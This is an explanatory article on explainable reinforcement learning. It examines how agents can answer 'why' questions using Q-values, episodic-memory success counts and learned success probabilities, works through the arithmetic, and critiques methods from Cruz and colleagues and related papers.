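# Episodic memory and Q-value based explanations of action choice in reinforcement learning agents

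## How a value-learning agent chooses, and what a "why" question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that returns a numerical reward. A trained agent often acts well but usually gives no reasons for its actions. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons, including answers to the basic question "Why did you do that, and not this?" An answer can draw on episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences, such as what the agent did in an earlier run and how that run ended. It can also draw on the agent's value estimates, or Q-values, which are the numbers it uses to pick its actions.

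### A robot in six rooms

At each step, the agent observes a state, which is the description of the situation available to it, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which may be zero. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to success or failure. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Under a given policy, the agent either always takes the same action in a given state or chooses at random with set probabilities.

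Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, tested several kinds of explanation on a small task. A simulated mobile robot starts in room 0 and has to find a table in room 5. Two symmetric routes lead there through rooms 1 to 4, each of which also has an exit out of the level. A robot that takes an exit cannot come back, so the episode ends in failure and a new one starts in room 0. The task has six states, one per room, and three actions: go through the left door, go through the right door, or stay put. Reaching room 5 brings a reward of +1 and taking an exit brings −1. (The paper's reward formula has 0 for the exits, but its text gives −1.) In one version, every move works as intended. In another, a move leads to the intended room with probability 0.9 and otherwise to some other room within reach.

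The agent's aim is to collect a high return, the sum of rewards from a moment onward, with later rewards discounted:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Cruz and colleagues set it to 0.9. The shortest route to the table takes three moves, so the +1 reward at the end is discounted to 0.9² = 0.81 when the robot is about to leave room 0. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the quality of an action in a state.

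### Learning the values

The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move. In the six-room task it uses SARSA, a method named for the five items in each correction: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent has already chosen in that state. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the action's value as estimated from this experience and the old estimate. The learning rate α, 0.3 in this task, is the fraction of the error that each update corrects.

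Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the robot happens to reach the table by the shortest route. Only the last door's Q-value changes, from 0 to 0.3, because no action follows the goal and the error is therefore the reward of 1. On a second run by the same route, the last door's value rises to 0.51, and the value of the door before it rises for the first time, to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081. The value of the door out of room 0 first rises on the third run, to only about 0.02. After two successes, every Q-value in room 0 is therefore still zero, while a record of the robot's episodes would already hold two successful runs through the same door. Explanations based on Q-values and on episodic memory can thus disagree quite badly early in training.

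Q-learning, the best-known alternative to SARSA, replaces Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action the agent actually picked, with the largest Q-value in the next state, max Q(s′, b) over all actions b. The maximum comes from the Bellman optimality equation, which the Q-values of an optimal policy satisfy. SARSA estimates the agent's return as it actually behaves, including its mistakes. If the robot still wanders through an exit now and then, that lowers the SARSA value of entering room 1. Q-learning estimates the return of an agent that makes no such mistakes from the next step on. An explanation that quotes a Q-value should therefore name the learning method.

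### From values to a choice

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and that is all. Greedy choice works badly during learning, since an action that looked poor at the first try may never get a second one. Epsilon-greedy choice is the simplest repair. With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks greedily. Cruz and colleagues used this rule in another of their tasks, where a robot arm sorts objects. In the six rooms they used softmax choice, which gives every action a probability that rises with its Q-value:

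P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / τ), with the sum over all actions b

The temperature τ controls how much differences in value affect the choice of action. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy, and at a very high τ all actions are about equally likely. Cruz and colleagues set τ to 0.25 and trained 20 agents for 300 episodes each.

The softmax rule makes some choices nearly certain and leaves others largely to chance, which limits what a true answer to "why" can be. In the room next to the goal, the right door has a Q-value near 1 and the exit a Q-value near −1, so the robot is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to choose the door. In room 0, by the end of training in the version with reliable moves, the Q-values of left and right were close together and that of staying was slightly lower, all of them above 0.6 on average. With illustrative values of 0.74 for left, 0.74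 for right and 0.66 for staying, the robot goes left about 37% of the time, goes right about 37% of the time and stays about 27% of the time, although staying achieves nothing. (At a temperature of 0.05, the share for staying would fall to about 9%.) A particular step to the right then results from the three Q-values and a random draw, and because left and right have the same value, merit cannot explain why the robot went right rather than left.

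### What the person wants to know

Cruz and colleagues list five kinds of question a person might ask a robot: what, why, why not, what if, and how to. They focus on "why" and "why not", which they consider most relevant to people without training in the field. Their examples are "Why did you step forward in the last movement?" and "Why did you not turn to the right in this situation?" People who ask either question often also want to know what the agent is trying to achieve, and it helps to treat that as a separate, third question.

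"Why did you go right?" is a question about one action. In room 0, a fair answer is that the right door opens onto a route to the table. "Why right rather than left?" is a contrastive question, and the action not taken, here left, is its foil. The answer has to mention a difference between the two actions, and in room 0 after training there is hardly any. If the foil is staying instead, the answer is that staying wastes a step, and discounting reduces the return by about a tenth for each wasted step. "What are you trying to do?" is a question about the goal, which is to reach the table without leaving the level. The designer specified that goal in the reward function, and no single Q-value contains it.

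Surveys of the field make similar distinctions. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action, and puts methods that present the agent's expected outcome in the single-action category. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) say that the approach of Cruz's group contrasts the selected action with its alternatives, so they treat it as answering "why not" questions in particular.

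In a small real-world trial of the navigation task, the robot moved right from room 0, and Cruz and colleagues showed the user one of two explanations. One gave a probability of reaching the table. The other, which is the kind the agent can most readily supply, was "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.744."

For a lay listener, this explanation fails on all three counts. It answers "why right?" with a number that has no familiar unit. Whether 0.744 is high depends on the size of the rewards and on the discount, and the listener knows neither. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the properly learned Q-values would also be ten times as large, but a greedy agent would behave exactly as before. The explanation doesn't answer "why not left?" because it omits the foil's value. It also doesn't mention a table, so the listener can't tell what the goal is.

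Adding the missing values still leaves the explanation hard to interpret. In *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, a set of lecture slides, Cruz (2023) describes an agent in a small grid world that moves down from its starting square. The Q-values are −0.181 for down, −0.411 for right, and −0.998 each for up and left. Down has the highest value, but the listener has to accept a negative number as a recommendation and guess whether the gap of 0.23 between down and right is large. Cruz also rules out verbal equivalents, such as saying that an action maximizes future reward or comes next under the optimal policy. These statements are true of any action a well-trained greedy agent takes, so they cannot distinguish one choice from another.

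An expert can learn more from 0.744. It is roughly 0.9 to the power 2.8, so a reward of 1 lies a little under three discounts away, which fits a short route with some wasted moves. The number also went into the softmax formula, so it helped to produce the choice. A probability of success, whether counted from recorded successes or computed another way, is far easier to understand. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), non-experts rated answers based on it above Q-value answers. But the six-room robot does not use a success probability when it picks a door. Milani and colleagues warn, about a different family of methods, against explanations that sound plausible but are not grounded in the agent's decision process, because the trust they create has no foundation. This worry applies here too, but less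 strongly, since a success rate at least describes what happened to the agent.

### A record kept in order to explain

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should keep a record for this purpose, but they had a different kind of agent in mind. They use "explainable agency" for an autonomous agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission with little or no interaction, then gives a summary and answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They thought this much harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system must.

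They ask four things of such an agent. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected from each. It must report the actions it carried out, at whatever level of detail the listener wants. It must explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It must put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognize. To do this, they say, the agent needs a representation of states, actions and choices that supports explanation, an episodic memory, and a way to search that memory when someone asks a question.

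Langley and colleagues say the memory should hold the states, actions and values that the agent considered during planning, its reasons for selecting some options over others, traces of what it then did, and the anomalies that made it revise the plan. They compare it to the think-aloud protocols that psychologists collect from people solving problems, except that the agent stores its protocol for later. They knew of earlier systems for simulated air combat and small-unit tactics that recorded decisions and answered questions about them afterwards, including hypothetical ones. They knew of none that met all four demands, and they do not build one in their two-page paper.

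A value-learning agent does not fit this specification well. The robot in the six rooms does not search through plans, so it has no chain of reasoning to write down. A complete record of one of its decisions would contain only the room, three Q-values, three probabilities, and the randomly drawn action. The record would be exact, but a lay listener would find it as opaque as the 0.744.

Cruz and colleagues credit Langley's group with the idea of an episodic memory, but their own agent stores different information. It keeps an ordered list of the state-action pairs in the current episode. When the episode reaches the goal, the program credits each pair on the list with a success. These records are enough to work out how often an action has led to success. They don't include Q-values, rejected alternatives or reasons, so they aren't enough to reconstruct why the agent preferred that action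 at the time.

This list and the replay buffer used in deep reinforcement learning both store past steps, but the buffer is used for training. It holds separate transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the learning algorithm typically draws random batches of them to update a neural network. The draws are random because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. The buffer usually has a fixed capacity and overwrites its oldest entries, and it need not record which transitions belonged to a successful episode. Cruz and colleagues used this sort of replay memory to train the agent in their object-sorting task, and without it the agent would learn differently. The six-room agent uses its episodic list only for explanations, so it would learn the same Q-values and walk through the same doors without the list.

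## Counting past successes and failures from recorded episodes

The six-room robot's list of moves comes from an earlier method, which Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew proposed in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In this method, an agent uses an episodic memory to answer "why" questions with the probability that an action leads to success and the number of moves it takes to reach the goal. They tested the method in two small grid worlds and claim that it lets the agent explain itself to non-experts at any moment during its operation. The probability is a ratio of two counts, so it is easy to see how the method produces it and where it can go wrong.

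### From a list of moves to a percentage

The method runs beside ordinary reinforcement learning and adds two tables to the table of Q-values. The transition count T_t(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. T_s(s, a) is the number of those uses that lay in successful episodes. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz and colleagues print the algorithm, which goes like this:

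1. At the start of an episode, the program empties the list.
2. Whenever the agent takes an action, the program adds the state-action pair to the list and raises T_t for that pair by one. The agent updates its Q-values as usual.
3. If the episode ends at the goal, the program goes through the list and raises T_s by one for every entry. After a failure it leaves T_s alone.
4. For each pair, the program divides T_s by T_t.

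The recorded success rate is T_s / T_t. The number of failures is T_t − T_s, so no separate table is needed for them. A pair that occurs three times in a successful list gets three credits. Every entry gets the same credit, whether the move helped, did harm or made no difference.

For example, suppose the robot has completed three episodes of a one-room version of the task, in which going right usually leads to the goal but sometimes to an exit.

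| Episode | Right: T_t | Right: T_s | Stay: T_t | Stay: T_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right, goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: right, exit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: stay, right, goal | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Going right has a success rate of 2/3 and staying has one of 1/1. By this measure, staying is the best action, although the robot has only ever reached the goal by going right.

The method's other quantity, the number of moves to the goal, would expose the mistake. It appears in the 2019 abstract as the number of "transactions" to reach the goal state, and Cruz writes it N_t in his slides. The program can calculate such a number from the list. In a successful episode, the last entry is one move from the goal, the entry before it is two moves away, and so on. The program can average these distances for each pair. In the toy record, going right is one move from the goal and staying is two, so a listener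 who hears both numbers can see that staying adds a move.

The average step count over successful episodes makes an action that usually fails look excellent if its successes are quick, so this average has to be reported with the success rate. In practice, the success rate has received nearly all the attention, and the algorithm in *Explainable robotic systems* doesn't compute a step count from the list.

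### Too few visits

The single success for "stay", in one try, is compatible with almost any true chance of success. An action that works 2.5% of the time has a 2.5% chance of working on its first try, so the standard exact 95% interval for one success in one try runs from 2.5% to 100%. For going right, with two successes in three tries, the interval runs from about 9% to 99%. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the record doesn't show which action is better. If the program has to rank them anyway, it can compare the lower ends of the intervals, which ranks going right above staying.

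The popular shortcut of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each action's record doesn't help here, because staying still scores higher, with 2/3 against 3/5 for going right. A minimum count is cruder but probably more useful to a lay listener. For an action used fewer than, say, 20 times, the robot would give no percentage and would report only that it has hardly tried the action.

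Either correction should count episodes, not uses of an action. Suppose the robot stays five times in a row, then goes right and reaches the goal. The algorithm records five successes in five uses of "stay", which gives the exact interval a lower bound of 48%, even though all five uses share a single outcome. Such repeats are a realistic concern in the six rooms, where a trained robot with the softmax rule still picks "stay" in room 0 about a quarter of the time.

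The printed algorithm has neither an interval nor a threshold. It also doesn't specify what to do with a state-action pair the agent has never tried, for which the ratio is 0/0. These omissions weaken the claim that the agent can explain itself at any moment, since many ratios early in training are based on only a few visits.

### The grid world and the six rooms

In his slides, Cruz gives the results for the starting square of a 3-by-4 grid world, whose Q-values appeared in the previous section.

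| Action in the starting square | Q-value | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
| Right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Up | −0.998 | 0% |
| Left | −0.998 | 0% |

If someone asks why the agent went down, it can answer that going down has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. If someone asks why it didn't go left, it can answer that going left has a probability of zero, compared with 73.6% for down. In this square, the actions rank in the same order by success rate as by Q-value.

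A success rate of zero can mean that an action always failed or, if the program fills empty entries with zeros, that the agent never tried it. The Q-values help distinguish these cases. One failure moves an estimate only part of the way toward the penalty, so a value as close to −1 as −0.998 suggests that the agent tried these moves many times and failed each time.

These figures appear in several papers, not always for the same action. In *Explainable robotic systems*, −0.181 and 73.6% illustrate a decision to go left. In the 2022 user study, Cruz and colleagues use 73.6% for a robot going south from a different square of a mock island, and give the Q-value as 0.181, dropping the minus sign. The repeated figures should be read as one result, not three.

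For the six rooms, Cruz and colleagues report the success rates from room 0 after 50 episodes. When every move works as intended, the rates are 48.09% for left, 70.46% for right and 64.24% for staying. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the robot might then say it moved right because that had the highest probability of finishing the task. When moves are unreliable, the order is reversed, with 68.99% for left, 51.02% for right and 58.65% for staying, and the suggested answer favors left. By the end of training, at 300 episodes, the three rates had come close together in both versions.

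The two routes are symmetric, so neither is inherently better. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which route the agent happened to explore first. That is plausible, because a robot that succeeds early on the right goes right more often and learns where the exits are along that route, while the rooms on the left stay unfamiliar. At episode 50 the left route is riskier for this robot, though it wouldn't be for one that had practiced both. "I know the right-hand route better" would be a fair explanation. "Right has the biggest probability of success" is also true, but a listener will probably take it as a fact about the building.

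The figure for staying lies between the other two in both versions. This makes sense, since a robot that stays must later leave by one of the two doors, and its chances of success depend on which one it takes. The 64.24% therefore gives almost no information about staying itself.

One robot's record also could not justify reporting these percentages to two decimal places. The paper's plots average 20 agents, so the percentages are presumably averages too, but a listener talks to a single robot. Suppose that in 50 episodes this robot left room 0 by the right door 30 times and by the left door 20 times, with success rates of 70% and 48%. The difference would be 22 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

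### What the ratio estimates, and for which policy

When the policy stays fixed, the ratio estimates the probability that an episode ends in success if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. This is an "every-visit" Monte Carlo estimate because it averages the outcomes of complete episodes and counts each visit to a state-action pair, including repeated visits within an episode. The estimate approaches the true probability as the number of episodes grows. This probability is also the Q-value that the agent would learn if success brought a reward of 1, everything else brought 0, and there were no discounting.

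Because the robot follows its policy after choosing the right door, the rate for that door, like a SARSA value, includes the effects of every mistake the robot makes in the rooms behind it. The rate can therefore be low even when the door was a good choice.

The policy changes during learning. Suppose the robot uses the right door 100 times early in training and succeeds 20% of the time, then uses it 100 times late in training and succeeds 90% of the time. The record holds 110 successes in 200 uses, so the robot will report a 55% chance of success, which is 35 points below its current chance. This error shrinks slowly. If the late success rate stays at 90%, the reported figure reaches 85% only after 1,300 late uses.

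A contrastive question makes the problem worse, because the foil (the alternative it asks about) is often an action that the agent gave up long ago. Suppose the robot tried the left door 20 times early on, when both doors had a 20% success rate, and never went back. Asked "why right rather than left?", it will compare 55% for the right door with 20% for the left. The whole difference comes from what the robot learned after it stopped trying the left door, and the record contains no evidence that left would do worse today.

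The six-room results may show a trace of this lag. In the version with unreliable moves, the counted rates ended slightly below a success probability that the agent learned step by step. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of discounting in the learned probability. But the counted rates aren't discounted either, so I'd look first at the early failures that remain in the counts, an explanation they don't consider.

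One remedy is to count only a window of recent uses. If the program uses only the last 50 uses of each action, the right door in the example scores about 90%, as it should. A smaller window makes the rate noisier. The standard error of a 90% rate is about 4 points with 50 uses and about 2 with 200. Another remedy is to give older uses less weight by multiplying both counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new use. With a factor of 0.98, the early period keeps about 12% of the weight and the reported rate is 82%. This method needs no extra storage, while a window requires storing the individual outcomes.

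Neither remedy does much for the abandoned left door if the program updates its record only when the robot uses it, because the door's last 50 uses are all old. It is better to shrink the counts of every pair after each episode, whether or not the robot used that pair. The left door's ratio then stays at 20%, but after 200 episodes at a factor of 0.98, its 20 uses together count as about a third of one use. With a minimum count, the robot would then not quote the ratio.

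The cleanest remedy is to stop learning and run many episodes in which the robot starts in room 0, is made to take the left door, and then follows its current policy. Every outcome comes from the policy the listener is asking about. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but with a real robot it means deliberately making moves that may well fail.

### How much memory the counts need

Cruz and colleagues state that the method uses O(s × a × l × n) memory, where s is the number of states, a the number of actions per state, l the average length of an episode and n the number of episodes. They conclude that the method doesn't suit large or continuous problems, and they present two other ways to obtain a success probability, partly to save memory.

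The printed algorithm needs far less memory than the stated formula suggests. It empties the list at the start of every episode, so the list never holds more than one episode. Apart from the success rates, the only data it adds and keeps between episodes are the two count tables. The six rooms have 18 state-action pairs, so the tables hold 36 whole numbers, while the formula gives 21,600 for 300 episodes of, say, four moves each.

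The paper's text describes a list that holds every pair from the whole learning process, which may be where the formula comes from. But each move adds one entry however many states there are, so even a list that the program never emptied would hold only 1,200 entries in this example. The formula isn't wrong as an upper bound, but it is much too loose to count against the method. The tables grow with s × a, and so does the table of learned success probabilities, which Cruz and colleagues offer as the alternative that uses less memory.

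Emptying the list has a different drawback, which is that the program keeps only two totals for each action. With a full log, it could apply a window, count episodes instead of uses, or point to a particular failure, such as the exit the robot took from room 3 in its twelfth episode. The totals provide much less than the searchable memory that Langley's group wanted.

### When no state comes back

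Counting works only if the same states occur repeatedly. In the object-sorting task, the state is a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colors, or 12,288 numbers, and the objects start in random positions, so the robot will practically never see the same image twice. Nearly every T_t would be 1, and each ratio would be 0 or 1 depending on how a single episode ended. The image in front of the robot when someone asks the question would usually have no count at all. Cruz and colleagues did not run the counting method on this task because no table can represent its states.

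One fix is to group similar states into cells and count by cell. If the cells are fine, there are soon too many of them. Describing the positions of six objects takes twelve coordinates, and dividing each coordinate into ten ranges gives a trillion cells, most of which the robot would never enter. Coarse cells recur, but they combine situations that call for different actions. A cell that ignored which object the arm was holding would mix carrying an object to its own table with carrying it to the wrong one, and the success rate for "move right" would be an average of the two. The same trade-off arises if the program counts every stored state within a set distance of the current one as a match, because someone has to choose the distance.

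### A spaceship in three stages

The number of states is a problem even in discrete tasks if they are long. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) applies the counting method to a task divided into stages. A spaceship starts in the top left corner of a 10 by 10 grid, with squares numbered 0 to 99 row by row, and has to return home through a wormhole in square 7. There are black holes near the starting corner, in squares 3, 13, 20 and 22, and entering one ends the episode. The ship must collect a shield in square 93 before it enters the wormhole, or it explodes.

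The agent learns three stages separately: from the start to square 31, just outside the ring of black holes; from there to the shield; and from the shield to the wormhole. Muñoz and colleagues trained it for 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 episodes respectively, with at most 10 moves per episode in the first stage and 100 in the others. A neural network supplies the Q-values, but this doesn't affect the counting, which uses only the square's number and the move's direction. Each stage has its own table of success rates, and an episode that runs out of moves counts as a failure.

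The resulting answers sound sensible. Going down from square 21, which is directly above square 31, has a success rate of 100%. In square 11, one square further up, the agent can explain that going left would give it a 25% probability of escaping the black holes, while going down gives it 60%. In the second stage, going down from square 83 collects the shield with 100% probability. In the third, going up from square 16 has an 80% chance of getting the ship home, compared with 30% for going left.

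The moves in this grid are reliable, and an agent in square 11 that follows the best route goes down twice and is out. The figure for going down is 60% rather than 100% partly because of early learning, but probably mostly because of exploration. Muñoz and colleagues used epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.7, which on the usual definition means that the agent picks a random direction 70% of the time, and there are four black holes right beside it. A rough calculation for an agent that already knows the best move in every square but still explores at this rate gives about 55% for going down and 30% for going left, which is very close to the reported figures.

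If the same agent stopped exploring, it would escape from square 11 whichever way it went first, though going left would take two more moves. The percentages are an accurate record of training, but when used to explain what a trained agent does, they include risks it no longer faces.

Muñoz and colleagues also averaged the three tables entry by entry to get one figure for the whole mission. No entry in the averaged table reaches 100%, which they consider correct because no single move guarantees a safe return. But the averaging would keep many entries below 100% anyway. Square 83 is eleven moves from the start, so the agent can't reach it in the first stage, which allows only ten. If the first table has a zero for that square, the average for going down from it can't exceed 67%, however good the move is.

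The chance of completing several stages in a row is the product of the chances of completing each one. For a ship in square 11 that has just set out, this means multiplying the 60% for going down by the chance of getting from square 31 to the shield and the chance of getting from the shield to the wormhole. If the last two were 80% and 70%, the ship would get home about 34% of the time, whereas the average of the three numbers is 70%. The averaged table instead combines the 60% with the second- and third-stage rates for going down from square 11, which apply to a ship that has already escaped the corner and then returned.

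The original algorithm could handle the mission without averaging if the state included the stage. There would then be 300 states and 1,200 state-action pairs, and an episode would count as a success only if the ship got home. The wormhole makes the stage necessary. Moving up from square 17 completes the mission if the ship has the shield and destroys the ship if it doesn't, so a table that lists only squares has to give one percentage for both cases.

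## Learning the probability of success alongside the Q-values

A recorded success rate gives the robot's first clumsy episode as much weight as its latest one. Cruz and colleagues' second method replaces the counts with a P-table, which is the same size as the agent's table of Q-values. The agent updates one entry in the P-table after every move. Each entry is a learned success probability, an estimate of the chance that the episode will end in success if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

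### The update

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

This is the SARSA rule with a success flag φ in place of the reward and no discount factor (equivalent to γ = 1). The flag is 1 on the move that completes the task and 0 on every other move. The other symbols mean the same as before, and α is still 0.3. The agent picks its actions from the Q-values alone, so the P-table does not affect its behavior.

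Discounting the P-table would mix how likely success is with how soon it comes. With γ at 0.9, a robot that always reached the table in three moves would have a value of 0.81 in room 0, which would wrongly suggest a 19% risk of failure. Without the discount the value is 1, but the P-table then doesn't distinguish quick routes from slow ones. Staying in room 0 delays the walk without making it less likely to succeed, and in the version with reliable moves all three learned probabilities ended close to 90%. The question "Why didn't you stay?" therefore has to be answered from the Q-values.

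The probability update cannot use the reward because the reward is on the wrong scale. With +1 for the table and −1 for an exit, an action that succeeds half the time has an undiscounted value of 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a value of 0.8. In the object-sorting task, a perfect run earns 3 points: 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last. Designers also often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. Cruz and colleagues see separating the reward from the flag as an advantage, since the reward can take whatever form helps the agent learn while the flag stays easy to interpret.

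The update must also treat the value after the end of an episode as 0, which the printed algorithm doesn't state. On the last successful move, the flag already supplies the full 1, and any value stored for the next state would be added to it. If every entry starts at 0.5, for example, the entries for room 5 stay at 0.5 because the robot never acts there, and the value of the last door approaches 1.5. The values of the earlier doors also approach 1.5, because no discount shrinks the error as it passes back to them. Starting the table at zero avoids the problem automatically. A neural network has no separate entries, and any training step can change its output for the final state, so the program has to use zero explicitly for that state's value.

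### Three successes in a row

Suppose the table starts at zero and the robot reaches the goal three times running by the same three doors.

| Successful run | Door out of room 0 | Second door | Last door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.657 |

For the last door, the first update adds 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30, the second adds 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 and the third adds 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147. After n successes the value is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

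A robot that has never failed would thus report a 66% chance of success at the last door and a 3% chance at the first, whereas counting would give 100% for both. The 3% comes mostly from the starting value, and the estimate for the first door takes 16 successes in a row to pass 90%. Cruz and colleagues report learned probabilities of zero in the first episodes. At that stage, the robot would do better to report its counts or say that it has barely begun learning.

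### Fast forgetting, noisy estimates

Each update keeps 70% of the old estimate. For a door whose outcome the robot observes directly, the latest outcome has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Outcomes more than ten uses old have a combined weight of about 3%. This avoids most of the lag seen in the counts. In the earlier example, the right door's true success rate rose from 20% to 90%, but the recorded rate had only reached 55% after 100 further uses. A directly updated learned probability would average 88% after ten uses.

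The estimate pays for this with noise that never goes away. If an action succeeds with a fixed probability p, the estimate eventually fluctuates around p with a standard deviation of

√( α / (2 − α) × p (1 − p) )

For α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.126, about the same as for a success rate counted over fewer than six tries. A single failure lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.63. If someone then asks why the robot prefers this door to one with a steady 70%, the estimates will wrongly show the other door as more likely to succeed. The published curves hide this problem because they average 20 agents, which reduces the standard deviation from about 13 percentage points to about 3.

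Cruz and colleagues use the same learning rate for both tables, but the P-table could have its own, because the robot doesn't use it to choose actions. With α = 0.05 the standard deviation falls to about 5 points, though an old outcome then takes 13 or 14 uses of the action to lose half its weight. Choosing α is much like choosing the window length in the counting method, and it does just as little to improve the estimate for a foil that the robot no longer tries.

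### One prediction among many

The P-table is a special case of a general value function, which predicts the future total of any chosen signal under a given policy. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot architecture made of many small learners of this kind, each of which learns the answer to one question about the world. Each learner has its own policy, reward, termination condition and terminal reward. To predict the six-room robot's chance of success, a learner would use the robot's own policy, a reward of 0 throughout, termination at the goal or an exit, and a terminal reward of 1 at the goal and 0 at an exit.

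Later texts state the definition more compactly. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) specifies a prediction by a signal, a discount and a policy, and notes that many existing temporal-difference algorithms (the family that includes SARSA) can learn it. The signal can be almost anything the program can compute from its observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the examples of whether there was just a loud bang and whether a tree is in view. If the signal is the reward, the prediction is the ordinary value function. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) lets the discount vary between transitions and sets it to 0 on the final one. This makes the terminal rule part of the definition, because the table's value for the state after the end is multiplied by zero.

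Other signals would let the robot answer questions that the P-table can't. A signal of 1 on every move gives the expected number of moves until the episode ends, and a signal of 1 only for the exit from room 3 gives the chance of that failure. Extra predictions can take little computation. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues (2012) had a mobile robot learn and make thousands of predictions ten times a second from one shared set of features.

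### A second network for a racing car

When the states are images, Cruz and colleagues suggest replacing the P-table with a second neural network, but they didn't test one. *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (Portugal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) tries this on a simulated racing car that has to complete a lap. The state is three consecutive 96-by-96-pixel grayscale images, and the car has twelve actions, each a combination of steering, accelerating and braking. One network learns Q-values by deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning. A second network with the same structure is supposed to learn the probability of success.

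The first version used the flag and no discount, as in the P-table, but its outputs went outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding a sigmoid, which maps any number into that range, fixed this, but the output then stayed at 0.6 throughout training. This is probably because, for every transition except the last in an episode, the update only moves one state's value toward the next state's, so a network that outputs 0.6 everywhere has no error to correct. Only final transitions can change its output, and each episode adds just one of them to a replay memory full of ordinary frames.

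Portugal and colleagues then restored the reward and the discount but kept the sigmoid. The result is hard to call a probability of success. The game gives 1,000 points divided by the number of track segments, minus a small time penalty, so a single reward can exceed 3 on a track of 300 segments, while the sigmoid's output can only move toward 1. The training target also uses the second network's largest output in the next state, but the car picks its actions by Q-value. When the two networks disagree about the best action, the second network describes a policy the car isn't following.

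Over five runs of 500 episodes, the second network's average output rose to about 0.75. A figure converted directly from the Q-values, described in the next section, reached 0.62. Portugal and colleagues consider the second network's estimate better, but they don't compare either figure with the share of laps the car finished. Both figures are also averages over all twelve actions, so they can't support the paper's sample answer, in which the car justifies one turn by a 75% chance of finishing the track.

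The resource comparison is more straightforward. Portugal and colleagues trained one agent with each method three times for 200 episodes.

| | Second network | Conversion from Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, summed over 40-episode periods | 51.66 GB | 48.48 GB |
| Average share of memory in use | 98% | 93% |
| Processor use | about the same | about the same |

The sums cover five periods, so the difference at any one time was about 0.6 GB, or 7%. Stored images take up much of the memory in both cases. On this evidence, the extra memory is a weak reason to avoid a second network.

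### Success predictors in 2026

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) make the same update work in neural networks, using much larger robot policies. These are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They prove that the policy's undiscounted value function is the best predictor of success by squared error. Their training rule pulls each prediction toward the next one, and the last prediction toward the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each update covers a whole episode, including its ending, which may be why their networks don't get stuck like the racing car's.

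They fit the predictor to a trained policy and evaluate it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Lower scores are better, and a predictor that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. The table shows results on tasks the predictor hadn't seen, averaged over 21 random splits of the tasks. Both columns use a recurrent network that takes the policy's internal features as input.

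| Policy and test | Trained directly on final outcomes | Trained step by step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO (simulated) | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX (real robot) | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka (real robot) | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 |

Step-by-step training helped in five of the six cases, but the scores vary a lot. The Franka data contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, so 0.215 is only a little better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a predictor from the simulated LIBERO tasks to the WidowX robot without retraining, it scored 0.413, far worse than always predicting 50%.

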